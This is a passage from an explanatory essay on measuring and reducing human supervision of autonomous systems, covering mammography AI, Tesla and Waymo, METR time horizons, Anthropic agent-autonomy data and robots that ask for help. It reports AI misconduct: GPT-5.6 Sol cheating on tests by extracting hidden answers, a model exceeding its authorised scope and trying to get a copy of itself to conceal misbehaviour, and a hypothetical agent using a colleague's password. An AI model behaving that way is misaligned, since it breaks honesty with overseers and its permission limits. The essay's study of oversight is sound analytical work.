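| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000 women) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000 women) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women wrongly called back | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, the radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, so each 1,000 readings yielded 5.5 cancers instead of 2.4. The trial was designed to test non-inferiority in interval cancers, with a margin of 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end is just inside the margin, so the trial showed non-inferiority, but not that using AI reduced interval cancers.

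Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, because some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. A clear fall in interval cancers would have been better evidence that the extra detections helped patients. The workload figure counts readings, not minutes, so it would overstate the time saved if a reading with the AI's marks takes longer.

MASAI compared the new arrangement with existing practice, but it had no group in which the AI read scans alone, so we can't tell from it what the remaining radiologists added or whether a hospital could remove them. The arrangement may have worked partly because nobody had to sit and watch a machine. A radiologist read every scan, and the AI directed the second reader to the scans most likely to contain a cancer.

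### What Tesla's figures measure

Tesla sells a Level 2 feature called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and changes lanes while a driver watches. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, reports major collision rates 40% to 69% lower with FSD, depending on the type of road, than in manually driven Teslas with safety features such as automatic emergency braking. According to zecar, a trade site, Tesla also claims 5.2 times fewer collisions with FSD than with manual driving in five EU countries.

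These figures compare a supervised system with people driving by themselves, so they do not measure the system alone. In its regulatory evidence, Tesla attributes the low collision rates to the software, the driver's ability to take over, and the cabin camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention.

The formula shows that supervised crash rates are weak evidence of how safe the software would be alone. In November 2025 Tesla reported 8.9 million miles per major collision with FSD and 5 million for manual driving with active safety features. Suppose the drivers supervising FSD never cause a collision themselves. If they prevent half of the collisions the software would otherwise have, the software alone would have one every 4.45 million miles, slightly more often than manual drivers. If they prevent 99%, it would have one every 89,000 miles, or 56 times as often as manual drivers.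 Tesla's reported figures are consistent with both. Waymo's driverless crash record doesn't have this problem, because nobody sits at the wheel.

The comparison is uncertain even as a measure of the car and driver together. Tesla considers manually driven Teslas the fairest benchmark, since the same sensors record the collisions in both groups. That is an advantage over comparing FSD with the average American car. But drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and the regulatory evidence doesn't adjust for weather, time of day or traffic. Tesla describes the results as associations, not as proof that FSD causes fewer collisions. Koopman adds in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025) that FSD reportedly switches off in sun glare, which is also hard for people, so those difficult miles count as manual driving.

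Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, also objects to how Tesla assigns collisions. Tesla counts a collision against FSD only if the feature was active within five seconds before the impact. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, requires companies to report crashes if such a system was active within 30 seconds. If FSD drifts towards a closed lane, the driver grabs the wheel, and the car hits a barrier eight seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as a manual collision.

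Tesla says the five-second window allows for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take control. Koopman replies that surprised drivers can need much longer. A wider window would introduce other errors, such as counting a driver who switches FSD off to park and scrapes a pillar 20 seconds later. Crashes between five and 30 seconds after FSD is switched off would have to equal 78% of the number Tesla counts to cancel FSD's whole advantage over manual driving. That seems like a lot, but outsiders can't check because Tesla doesn't publish much of the relevant data.

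Tesla could settle much of this dispute by publishing the number of collisions in each five-second interval after FSD switches off. If drivers crash unusually often in the first half-minute, the handover, or the situation that led to it, probably caused the extra crashes. In June 2026 Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated the five-second window (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026)). Their letter also criticised Tesla's leaders for saying that a car using FSD was "10x safer" than one driven by a person. Even if that figure were right, it would apply to a car with an attentive driver, and a driver who stopped watching because of it would remove part of what made the car safe.

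### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so traffic in both directions had to wait. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal body that investigates transport accidents, describes these events but does not yet give a probable cause.

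The human supervisor seems to have made the result worse here. The car was behaving correctly when it asked for help, and the only human contribution was a wrong answer. The car was allowed to reject the answer, but a car that asks for help because it can't identify the signals is unlikely to notice a mistake about them. Senator Markey's office wondered whether a slow connection or an assistant without an American driving licence had caused the mistake (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey). Waymo's average delay to its assistants in the United States is 150 milliseconds, which seems far too short to explain it.

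It is less certain that the car would have stayed stopped without the advice. NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026, because most of the reported school bus violations happened after Waymo said it had fixed the software. The suspected defect makes cars pass a bus after slowing down or stopping (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). So the software may also make this mistake on its own, and a correct answer from the assistant would have prevented it. Removing the remote assistants could make violations rarer or more common, depending on how often their answers are wrong and what the car does when nobody replies.

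Six vehicles passed the bus that morning, the Waymo and five driven by people. Waymo's chief safety officer said that its cars perform better than people around school buses, and pointed out that human drivers in the district had committed more than 10,000 violations a year (CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). The district had recorded about two dozen by Waymo. But people drive past school buses far more often than Waymo's cars do, so a comparison needs the number of encounters as well as the number of violations.

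The assistants' average accuracy matters less here than which mistakes they make, because wrongly saying that a bus has active signals makes the car wait for a minute, while wrongly saying that it doesn't may cause the car to hit a child. Waymo could therefore keep the car waiting if one assistant says "yes" and require two to say "no" before it moves. If each assistant wrongly says "no" for one in 100 buses with active signals, and their mistakes are independent, both would be wrong for one in 10,000. The real improvement would be smaller, because two people looking at the same unclear picture are likely to make the same mistake.

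## Measuring software agents: task length, approvals and interruptions

Like Waymo's cars, AI agents that write and test software do most of a job themselves, sometimes stop to ask a person a question, and carry on with the answer. Researchers usually measure what an agent can do by the length of the tasks it completes. They measure its supervision by how long it runs without a person, how often its actions go ahead without approval, and how often somebody interrupts it.

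### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, publishes the best-known measure of task length, which it calls the time horizon. The calculation has four steps:

1. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long each one takes them. For some of the longest tasks it estimates the time instead.
2. The agent attempts the same tasks without human help, and METR records which attempts succeed.
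3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time.
4. METR reads off the task length at which the curve predicts a particular success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, the curve has the form

predicted share of successes = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

where β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the share is one half whatever β is. Here are the predictions for an agent with a 16-hour horizon, taking β = 1 for simplicity:

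| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success of the agent |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |

The picking robot had a single failure share, *p*, for a fixed mix of items, but a software agent's *p* depends on task length. The agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which *p* reaches one half.

This agent's 80% horizon is 4 hours. With a flatter curve (β = 0.8), it would be only 2.8 hours, although the 50% horizon would still be 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out that the 80% horizon is always much shorter than the 50% horizon, and more useful for deciding how much work to give an agent without review.

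### Why a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean 16 unattended hours

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that these hours are the time a person would need, so they measure the difficulty of the task rather than how long the agent runs. An agent might finish or fail a 16-hour task in 40 minutes, so the horizon doesn't show how long it can be left unsupervised.

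It would get such a task wrong half the time, which is too often for most jobs. It is more reliable on each shorter task, but the failures add up if nobody checks between them. If someone leaves the agent in the table with four separate 4-hour tasks overnight, the chance that all four are right in the morning is 0.8⁴, or 41%, assuming the failures are independent.

The test tasks are also tidier than most real work. In their review of AI agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) accept the horizon as evidence of capability but not of how long an agent can safely be left unattended. METR's agents work in a test environment where mistakes have no outside consequences. On a company's live systems, one failed attempt may do no harm and another may delete the customer database, but each would count as a single failure on METR's curve.

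The general pattern seems to hold outside the test. In Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report, which covers real use of Claude, the success rate was also lower on tasks that would take a person longer.

### Three horizons for one model

The human times have the weaknesses of any human baseline, and METR has few long tasks. According to Metavert, a January 2026 update increased the number of tasks that would take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. If an agent completes most of these, METR has little left to measure, and it considers measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

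The figures are imprecise even well below that limit. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350.

The most recent model with a published METR horizon appears to be OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

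METR normally counts these attempts as failures, but it also calculated the horizon in two other ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The way cheating is scored can greatly change an agent's measured success rate. Suppose an agent attempts a long task ten times, solves it honestly twice, cheats five times and fails three times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% (two in five) if the cheating attempts are left out.

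Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work.

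METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve the post, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

The cheating may matter more than the horizon when deciding how closely to supervise an agent. A supervisor who only checks whether the tests pass would accept many of these attempts as finished work. The share of failures the supervisor catches (*d* in the picking robot example) could be close to zero for this kind of failure.

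### How long agents run in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how much ordinary users supervise agents. It covers millions of interactions from two sources. One is Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. The other is the service customers use to build their own agents, where Anthropic analysed 998,481 actions but couldn't link them into sessions.

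Anthropic measured the length of "turns" in Claude Code. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in early October 2025 to more than 45 minutes by January 2026. It then fell somewhat, possibly because Claude Code had gained many new users or because people had returned to work from their holiday projects.

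The increase was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic concludes that better models were not the only cause, and that users were probably learning to trust the tool with more ambitious work. It also infers, on weaker evidence, that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them. For this it compares the 42-minute turns with METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but notes that the first figure is how long the agent ran and the second is how long a person would need for the task.

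Turn length by itself is a poor measure of autonomy. A faster model would look less autonomous because it finishes the same work in a shorter turn, while a model that spent an hour making no progress would look more autonomous. Definitions also differ between studies. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a company that sells software analytics, defines a turn as a run of activity between two human inputs. Under that definition, turn length could depend on whether clicking "approve" counts as an input.

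Anthropic also found that, among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The two trends together are more informative than either alone, because if people had intervened less out of inattention, results would probably not have improved. But the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, whereas the intervention figure appears to cover all sessions. Claude also judged which sessions succeeded, so the improvement could have been inflated if it rated its own work too highly.

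### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Taken alone, these figures suggest that people supervise less as they gain experience.

More experienced users interrupted Claude more often, however, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

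Such a change would affect both figures even if the amount of supervision stayed the same. Suppose the agent goes wrong in 10 of 100 turns, and two users each catch eight of the mistakes. One reviews each action before it runs and catches them by refusing permission. The other turns on automatic approval, watches the screen and catches them by interrupting. The interruption rates are 0% and 8%. A company that published only its automatic approvals would make the second user look careless, and one that published only interruptions would make the agent look worse when the second user ran it.

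Other explanations also fit the data. Experienced users may give Claude harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. The people who reach 750 sessions may always have worked differently from those who gave up after 20. Interruptions could also rise per turn while falling per hour of the agent's work. If a new user's turns average one minute and an experienced user's average three, interrupting 5% of the new user's turns means three interruptions an hour, while interrupting 9% of the experienced user's turns means only 1.8.

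The records also don't show who was watching. Someone who turns on automatic approval and walks away leaves the same log as someone who watches carefully and sees nothing wrong. Manual approval has a similar problem. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites a 93% approval rate for permission prompts, which could mean that the agent mostly proposes sensible actions or that people approve them without reading.

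### Questions from the agent

Claude Code also stops by itself to ask for clarification, and it does so more often than users interrupt it. On the most complex tasks it asks more than twice as often as on the simplest. These are the most common reasons for each kind of stop, as classified by Claude:

| Why Claude stopped to ask | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add technical context or corrections | 32% |
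| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | They changed what they wanted | 5% |

Nearly a fifth of the interruptions (the last three rows) had nothing to do with a mistake by the agent. The agent's questions also vary in how necessary they are. Even a very capable agent needs a person to supply a missing password, but it could choose between two workable approaches itself. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Still, asking more often on difficult work may be a good sign, as with the invoice program that referred doubtful cases to a clerk.

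On the service for customers' own agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Across all tasks, 73% of actions seemed to have a person involved, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Claude also made these classifications, and when Anthropic checked them by hand, it found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The true share of supervised actions is therefore probably lower, although a customer's staff may also review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

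### AI research that Claude "leads"

AI companies have started to publish measures of how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, introduced one such index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

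Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of it was at AL5.

Anthropic's own models made the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI's work carries risk. Staff may also write about Claude's successes more readily than about time spent repairing its code, which would make the ratings too high even if the rater were impartial.

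The 26% is the share of the work that reaches a certain level, so it measures neither performance nor the amount of supervision. The index gives a task that Claude led the same level whether an engineer spends ten minutes checking it or three hours.

Anthropic's other figures show that much of the supervision is automated. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it went ahead and blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or one in 47,000. A second monitor flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached people. The staff who assigned the work presumably checked some of it too.

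A low number of blocked actions is ambiguous in the same way as a low number of human interventions. The agents may rarely do anything harmful, or the monitor may miss most of their harmful actions.

### An outside assessment of Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's research from mid-August to late October 2026, with access to internal data and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI, but calls this guess very uncertain.

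The researchers told METR that AI mainly assisted them rather than making fully autonomous contributions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's view that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although staff described signs that it might soon. The doubling in speed therefore came from people and AI working together, and doesn't show that AI could do half the research by itself.

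Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls, putting their own speed-up at as much as 12 times. METR considered this very weak evidence. An employee could be right about the work that AI speeds up and still overestimate the effect on the company. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it 12 times faster, the other half takes as long as before, so the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

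Outsiders can't check much of METR's assessment either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. But METR was free to disagree with the company in public, and did so in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

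### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made the measurements itself.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Those successes should be credited to the agent and its supervisor together. If agents attempted 100 such tasks and 60 succeeded, 31 of them with a person's help, only 29 would have succeeded without intervention, though the agents might have completed some of the other 31 alone. The reported figure covers only successful tasks, so it doesn't show how often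 the agents failed.

An intern who needs help with half of their successful tasks may still be very useful, so the figure doesn't refute OpenAI's claim. But it shows that the claim is about how good the work is when a researcher directs it, not whether the system can work without that direction.

### When the engineering works and the research doesn't

Kirgis and colleagues tested research ability more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

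The sample is only two papers, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach, but they probably knew better than anyone what a convincing answer would require. They assessed a part of research that a test with a fixed answer leaves out, since an agent can write code that runs and still choose the wrong experiment or draw a conclusion that the data don't support. No person did any of the engineering, so a log of the two projects might have shown complete autonomy.

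### Ability and staying within limits

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the problem was that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, not that it was too weak to do the work.

A time horizon doesn't measure whether an agent stays within its permissions. Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a fault in one program. The agent finds a colleague's password, changes a shared server and gets the program running. If the only test is whether the program runs, the attempt counts as a success. But nobody gave the agent permission to use the password or change the server, and a more capable agent may find more ways to exceed its permissions. Zhu and Cai make a related distinction between choosing better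 actions, having more tools, and having reliable authorisation, checking and recovery. They found that researchers often document the first two more directly than the last.

A buyer therefore needs to know how often an agent exceeds its authority as well as how often it finishes the job. Suppose one agent completes 70% of its tasks and exceeds its authority in one run in 10,000, while another completes 90% and does so in one run in 100. Over 1,000 tasks, the second completes 200 more but exceeds its authority about ten times, while the first probably never does. The second is more capable but less fit to run unattended, unless its violations are harmless or something else stops them in time.

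Under the zero-failure rule used for road deaths, a developer would need about 30,000 runs without an overstep to show with 95% confidence that an agent oversteps its limits in fewer than one run in 10,000. Even then, the agent might behave differently in real use. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about the test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If an agent can tell that it is being tested, a clean record is weaker evidence that it will stay within its limits when nobody is checking.

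## Whether needing less supervision is the right goal

A developer who trusts an agent's clean record will probably check it less often, and many people would call that progress. Robotaxi companies likewise advertise more cars per assistant, and software companies advertise longer runs without a person. The argument for treating less supervision as a goal has four premises:

1. Human attention is scarce and costly.
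2. Of two systems with equal results, the one that needs less attention is better.
3. The supervision a system receives shows how much it needs.
4. People lose nothing else of value when supervision falls.

If all four premises are true, developers and buyers should reduce supervision as far as they can without making the results worse. People often leave out that last condition, but premise 2 applies only to systems with equal results.

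### The case for less supervision

Supervising an autonomous system can take as much labor as the work the system was meant to replace. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis with a supervisor in each needs as many people on duty as 3,000 ordinary taxis. A worker who spends a shift watching a picking robot make 1,000 picks could have made them herself.

Some systems also do far too much for people to check. Anthropic's automatic monitor examined more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. Reviewing them by hand at five seconds each would take about 1.4 million hours, or a month's work for roughly 8,700 people.

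In other places, people can't supervise in real time. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover around a rock in time. Olsen and Goodrich compare this delay to neglect, because the robot has to manage by itself until the next instruction arrives. An automatic brake also has to act before a person can respond, but on a much shorter timescale.

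Less supervision can improve the results when the machine rarely fails, because a supervisor who often spoils good runs then does more harm than good.

This is a strong case for using little human attention, but not for using none. Olsen and Goodrich, whose measures favour robots that people can leave alone, call robots that need no human intervention an "interesting but ultimately marginal goal". They want each minute of human attention to achieve more. By that standard, a robot that produces a much better result with ten minutes of help may be preferable to one that takes no help.

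Premise 1 therefore seems right in general, although how much people give up by paying attention varies a lot. Someone already in the room with nothing else to do gives up almost nothing by spending a minute on it, unlike a surgeon in the middle of an operation.

### Robots that ask for help

Premise 2 is hard to apply because equal results in the past don't guarantee equal results later. Suppose two programs each file 980 of 1,000 invoices correctly in a normal month, but one works unaided and the other asks a clerk about 30 doubtful invoices. The unaided program gets the same results with less supervision that month. If a large supplier then changes its invoice format and 200 invoices become hard to read, the program that asks sends most of them to the clerk, while the other files them wrongly without warning.

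A defender of premise 2 can correctly reply that the two programs never had equal results, because a fair comparison would include months when formats change. But a buyer who has seen only normal months can't make that comparison and may conclude that the 30 questions waste the clerk's time.

Asking for help is useful only if the system does it at the right moments. A robot that asks about everything saves no work, and people may stop reading its questions. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, an early method for deciding when to ask. The user chooses a success rate, and the method determines when the robot has to ask to reach it.

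In their example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The robot then follows these steps:

1. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option for anything not listed.
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
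4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

The threshold comes from a statistical technique called conformal prediction. Developers collect *N* example situations in which they know the correct step. They score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct step, so a high score means the model did badly. They then sort the scores from lowest to highest. If the user accepts a failure rate of ε, the cutoff *q* is the score in this position, rounded up to a whole number:

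(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)

The threshold is 1 − *q*. With 99 examples and a target of 90% success, *q* is the 90th lowest score. Suppose *q* is 0.75, so the threshold is 0.25. If the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.50 and the metal one 0.35, both are above the threshold, so the robot asks. If there is only one bowl and the model gives it 0.92, the robot goes ahead.

This works because the score of a new situation of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th of the 99 scores, in which case the correct step passes the threshold. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the system then asks more questions.

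If each of a task's five steps had an independent 90% chance of success, the whole task would succeed only about 59% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore score each example task by its worst step, so that the 90% chance of success applies to the whole task. In their experiments, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods they compared it with.

The guarantee depends on people answering correctly. If the robot requests help in 40% of tasks and people answer 5% of those requests wrongly, another 2% of tasks fail, and the success rate drops from 90% to about 88%. Waymo's car in Austin sent a sensible question about the school bus and got a wrong answer. The guarantee also requires new situations to resemble the examples used to set the threshold, so a threshold set in one kitchen may not work in another. Because the 90% is an average, the robot could succeed almost every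 time on common tasks and only half the time on rare, dangerous ones.

Later methods have mostly tried to reduce unnecessary questions. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) explains that when probabilities are badly calibrated, too many options pass the threshold and the robot asks too often. In its method, the model first lists what the person might have meant and gives each meaning a probability. This made the probabilities more accurate, and the robot asked for help less often.

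Many newer robots run vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements instead of choosing from a written list of steps. *INSIGHT* (2025) uses the model's uncertainty about each small piece of its output to decide when such a robot should ask for help. It found conformal prediction useful as a baseline but concluded that long sequences of movements need methods designed for them. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets its threshold by running whole tasks and checking whether they succeed, because one uncertain movement can change the rest of the task.

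With KnowNo, the user sets the success rate, which determines how often the robot asks for help. A developer could eliminate these questions by accepting a high enough failure rate, so asking fewer questions is an improvement only if the success rate hasn't fallen too.

### Supervision received and supervision needed

Premise 3 is the weakest of the four. If a company dismisses half its supervisors, the hours of supervision halve even though the machine hasn't changed. Supervision also falls when people get bored, or when a manager with a bonus for fewer interventions tells staff to wait longer before stepping in. This last case is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target.

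A system can also receive more supervision than it needs. Olsen and Goodrich note that users who don't trust a robot step in much sooner, so the same robot can have a shorter neglect time with a nervous user than with a relaxed one.

In a 2026 paper on people who oversee AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues warn that reviewers may disagree with an agent less often because they have become more compliant, not because the agent has improved. They suggest checking how long each review takes. Suppose a reviewer approves 95% of an agent's actions in both January and June, but the average review shrinks from 40 seconds to 6. The reviewer may have become more skilled or may have stopped reading. If reviews of complicated actions take no longer than reviews of simple ones, it is more likely that the reviewer has stopped reading.

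The paper also describes how weak supervision could get weaker. Developers often train agents on people's approvals, and a tired reviewer tends to approve a fluent, confident summary. Training that treats approval as success could therefore teach the agent to write summaries that are easy to skim. The risk is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

Corrected results can hide how much supervision a system needs. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this "masking". If the machine alone succeeds in a share *s* of tasks, and a reviewer who checks everything catches and corrects a share *c* of its failures, the share of good results is

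*s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*

If the machine succeeds 66.7% of the time on its own (*s*) and the reviewer corrects 70% of its failures (*c*), the success rate after correction is 90%. Someone who sees only the corrected results would overestimate the machine's own success rate by 35%, and might remove the reviewer whose corrections account for the difference. In Azevedo's simulations, a policy based on corrected results gave the machine 36% too much authority.

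Masking can also hide a decline. Suppose the machine's own success rate falls from 90% to 80% while the reviewer still corrects 90% of its failures. The success rate after review drops only from 99% to 98%, which few managers would notice. If they then remove the reviewer, one task in five will fail.

The remedy is to record what the machine did before anyone corrected it, or to test it without help, as the Berkeley researchers did with their robot arms.

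### Testing the supervisor

A company can also plant failures to test whether its supervisors still catch them. Suppose the warehouse puts 50 wrong items into the robot's boxes over a month, and a colleague removes any that the supervisor misses before the boxes leave. If she corrects 30, her catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 74%. That is below the 80% she caught earlier, so a recent drop in her interventions probably doesn't show that the robot has improved.

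The test should record separately whether the supervisor noticed each fault and whether she corrected it. If she noticed 40 of the 50 faults but corrected only 30, extra time or better controls would help her more than being told to pay attention. The warehouse should also check whether the boxes she changed needed changing, because a supervisor could catch every planted fault by rejecting everything doubtful.

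Planting faults on a public road would be reckless, but a robotaxi company could mix recorded scenes with known answers into its remote assistants' work. If a few of those scenes showed a school bus with its lights flashing, the company would learn, without putting a child at risk, how often its assistants give the dangerous answer.

If the planted faults are easier to spot than real ones, the catch rate will be too high. Supervisors may also learn to recognise them, for example if the planted bottle always has the same label. Mitchell and colleagues call planted faults "canaries" and suggest giving supervisors who miss them a break, a different task or more training. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff performance instead.

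Developers can similarly test an agent with tasks it can't complete. One example in the paper is a request to summarise a file that somebody has deliberately deleted. A good agent reports that the file is missing instead of inventing a summary.

### What else people lose

Premise 4 is false as stated, because supervision corrects errors and can also provide a person who is responsible for the result. If a clerk has to approve each refund, a customer who is refused one can ask the clerk why.

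But keeping a supervisor doesn't guarantee meaningful responsibility. Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for harm they can't prevent. A clerk who has three seconds to review each refund can't judge it properly but may still take the blame. It would often be fairer to hold the company responsible for deciding to use the program, even if a clerk clicked "approve".

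People may also lose skills, as the fall in Polish doctors' detection rates after they started using AI suggests. A defender of the argument can reply that people can practise separately, and that some skills, such as a lift attendant's, aren't worth preserving. But the skill matters if someone may have to take over from the machine, and the company should then count practice as part of the cost of running it. If twenty supervisors each practise for two hours a week, that takes 40 hours, the equivalent of one full-time job.

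People might also lose the power to stop the system. That power is part of oversight, which people can keep even with much less supervision. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that intervention should be possible but rare. If people have to step in routinely, the company should replace or reconfigure the system.

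One of his examples is a car that parks itself. If the driver sees a group of small children approaching, she can pause the car until they have passed. If the car is about to roll over the soil around a tree, she can briefly take the wheel. In both cases, the car then resumes parking.

The driver can stop the car only because she is watching. A stop button in an empty control room is useless unless an alarm brings somebody to it in time. The button also has to work when the software fails, so it shouldn't depend on the program it is meant to stop. Stopping isn't always safe, for example when a car is on a railway crossing.

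Herrmann also describes a useful intervention that corrects nothing. An AI system warns that a pump is about to fail, and the plant operator ignores the warning to find out whether it is right. She may keep a spare pump ready. Afterward, she knows more about how far to trust the system's warnings. A company that treats every intervention as something to avoid would discourage this kind of learning.

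The argument can still hold despite these objections if premise 4 is weakened. Companies can often preserve responsibility, skill and the power to stop a system with much less attention than constant watching. But they have to set aside resources for these deliberately, because a count of supervision hours won't include them.

### How much control people should keep

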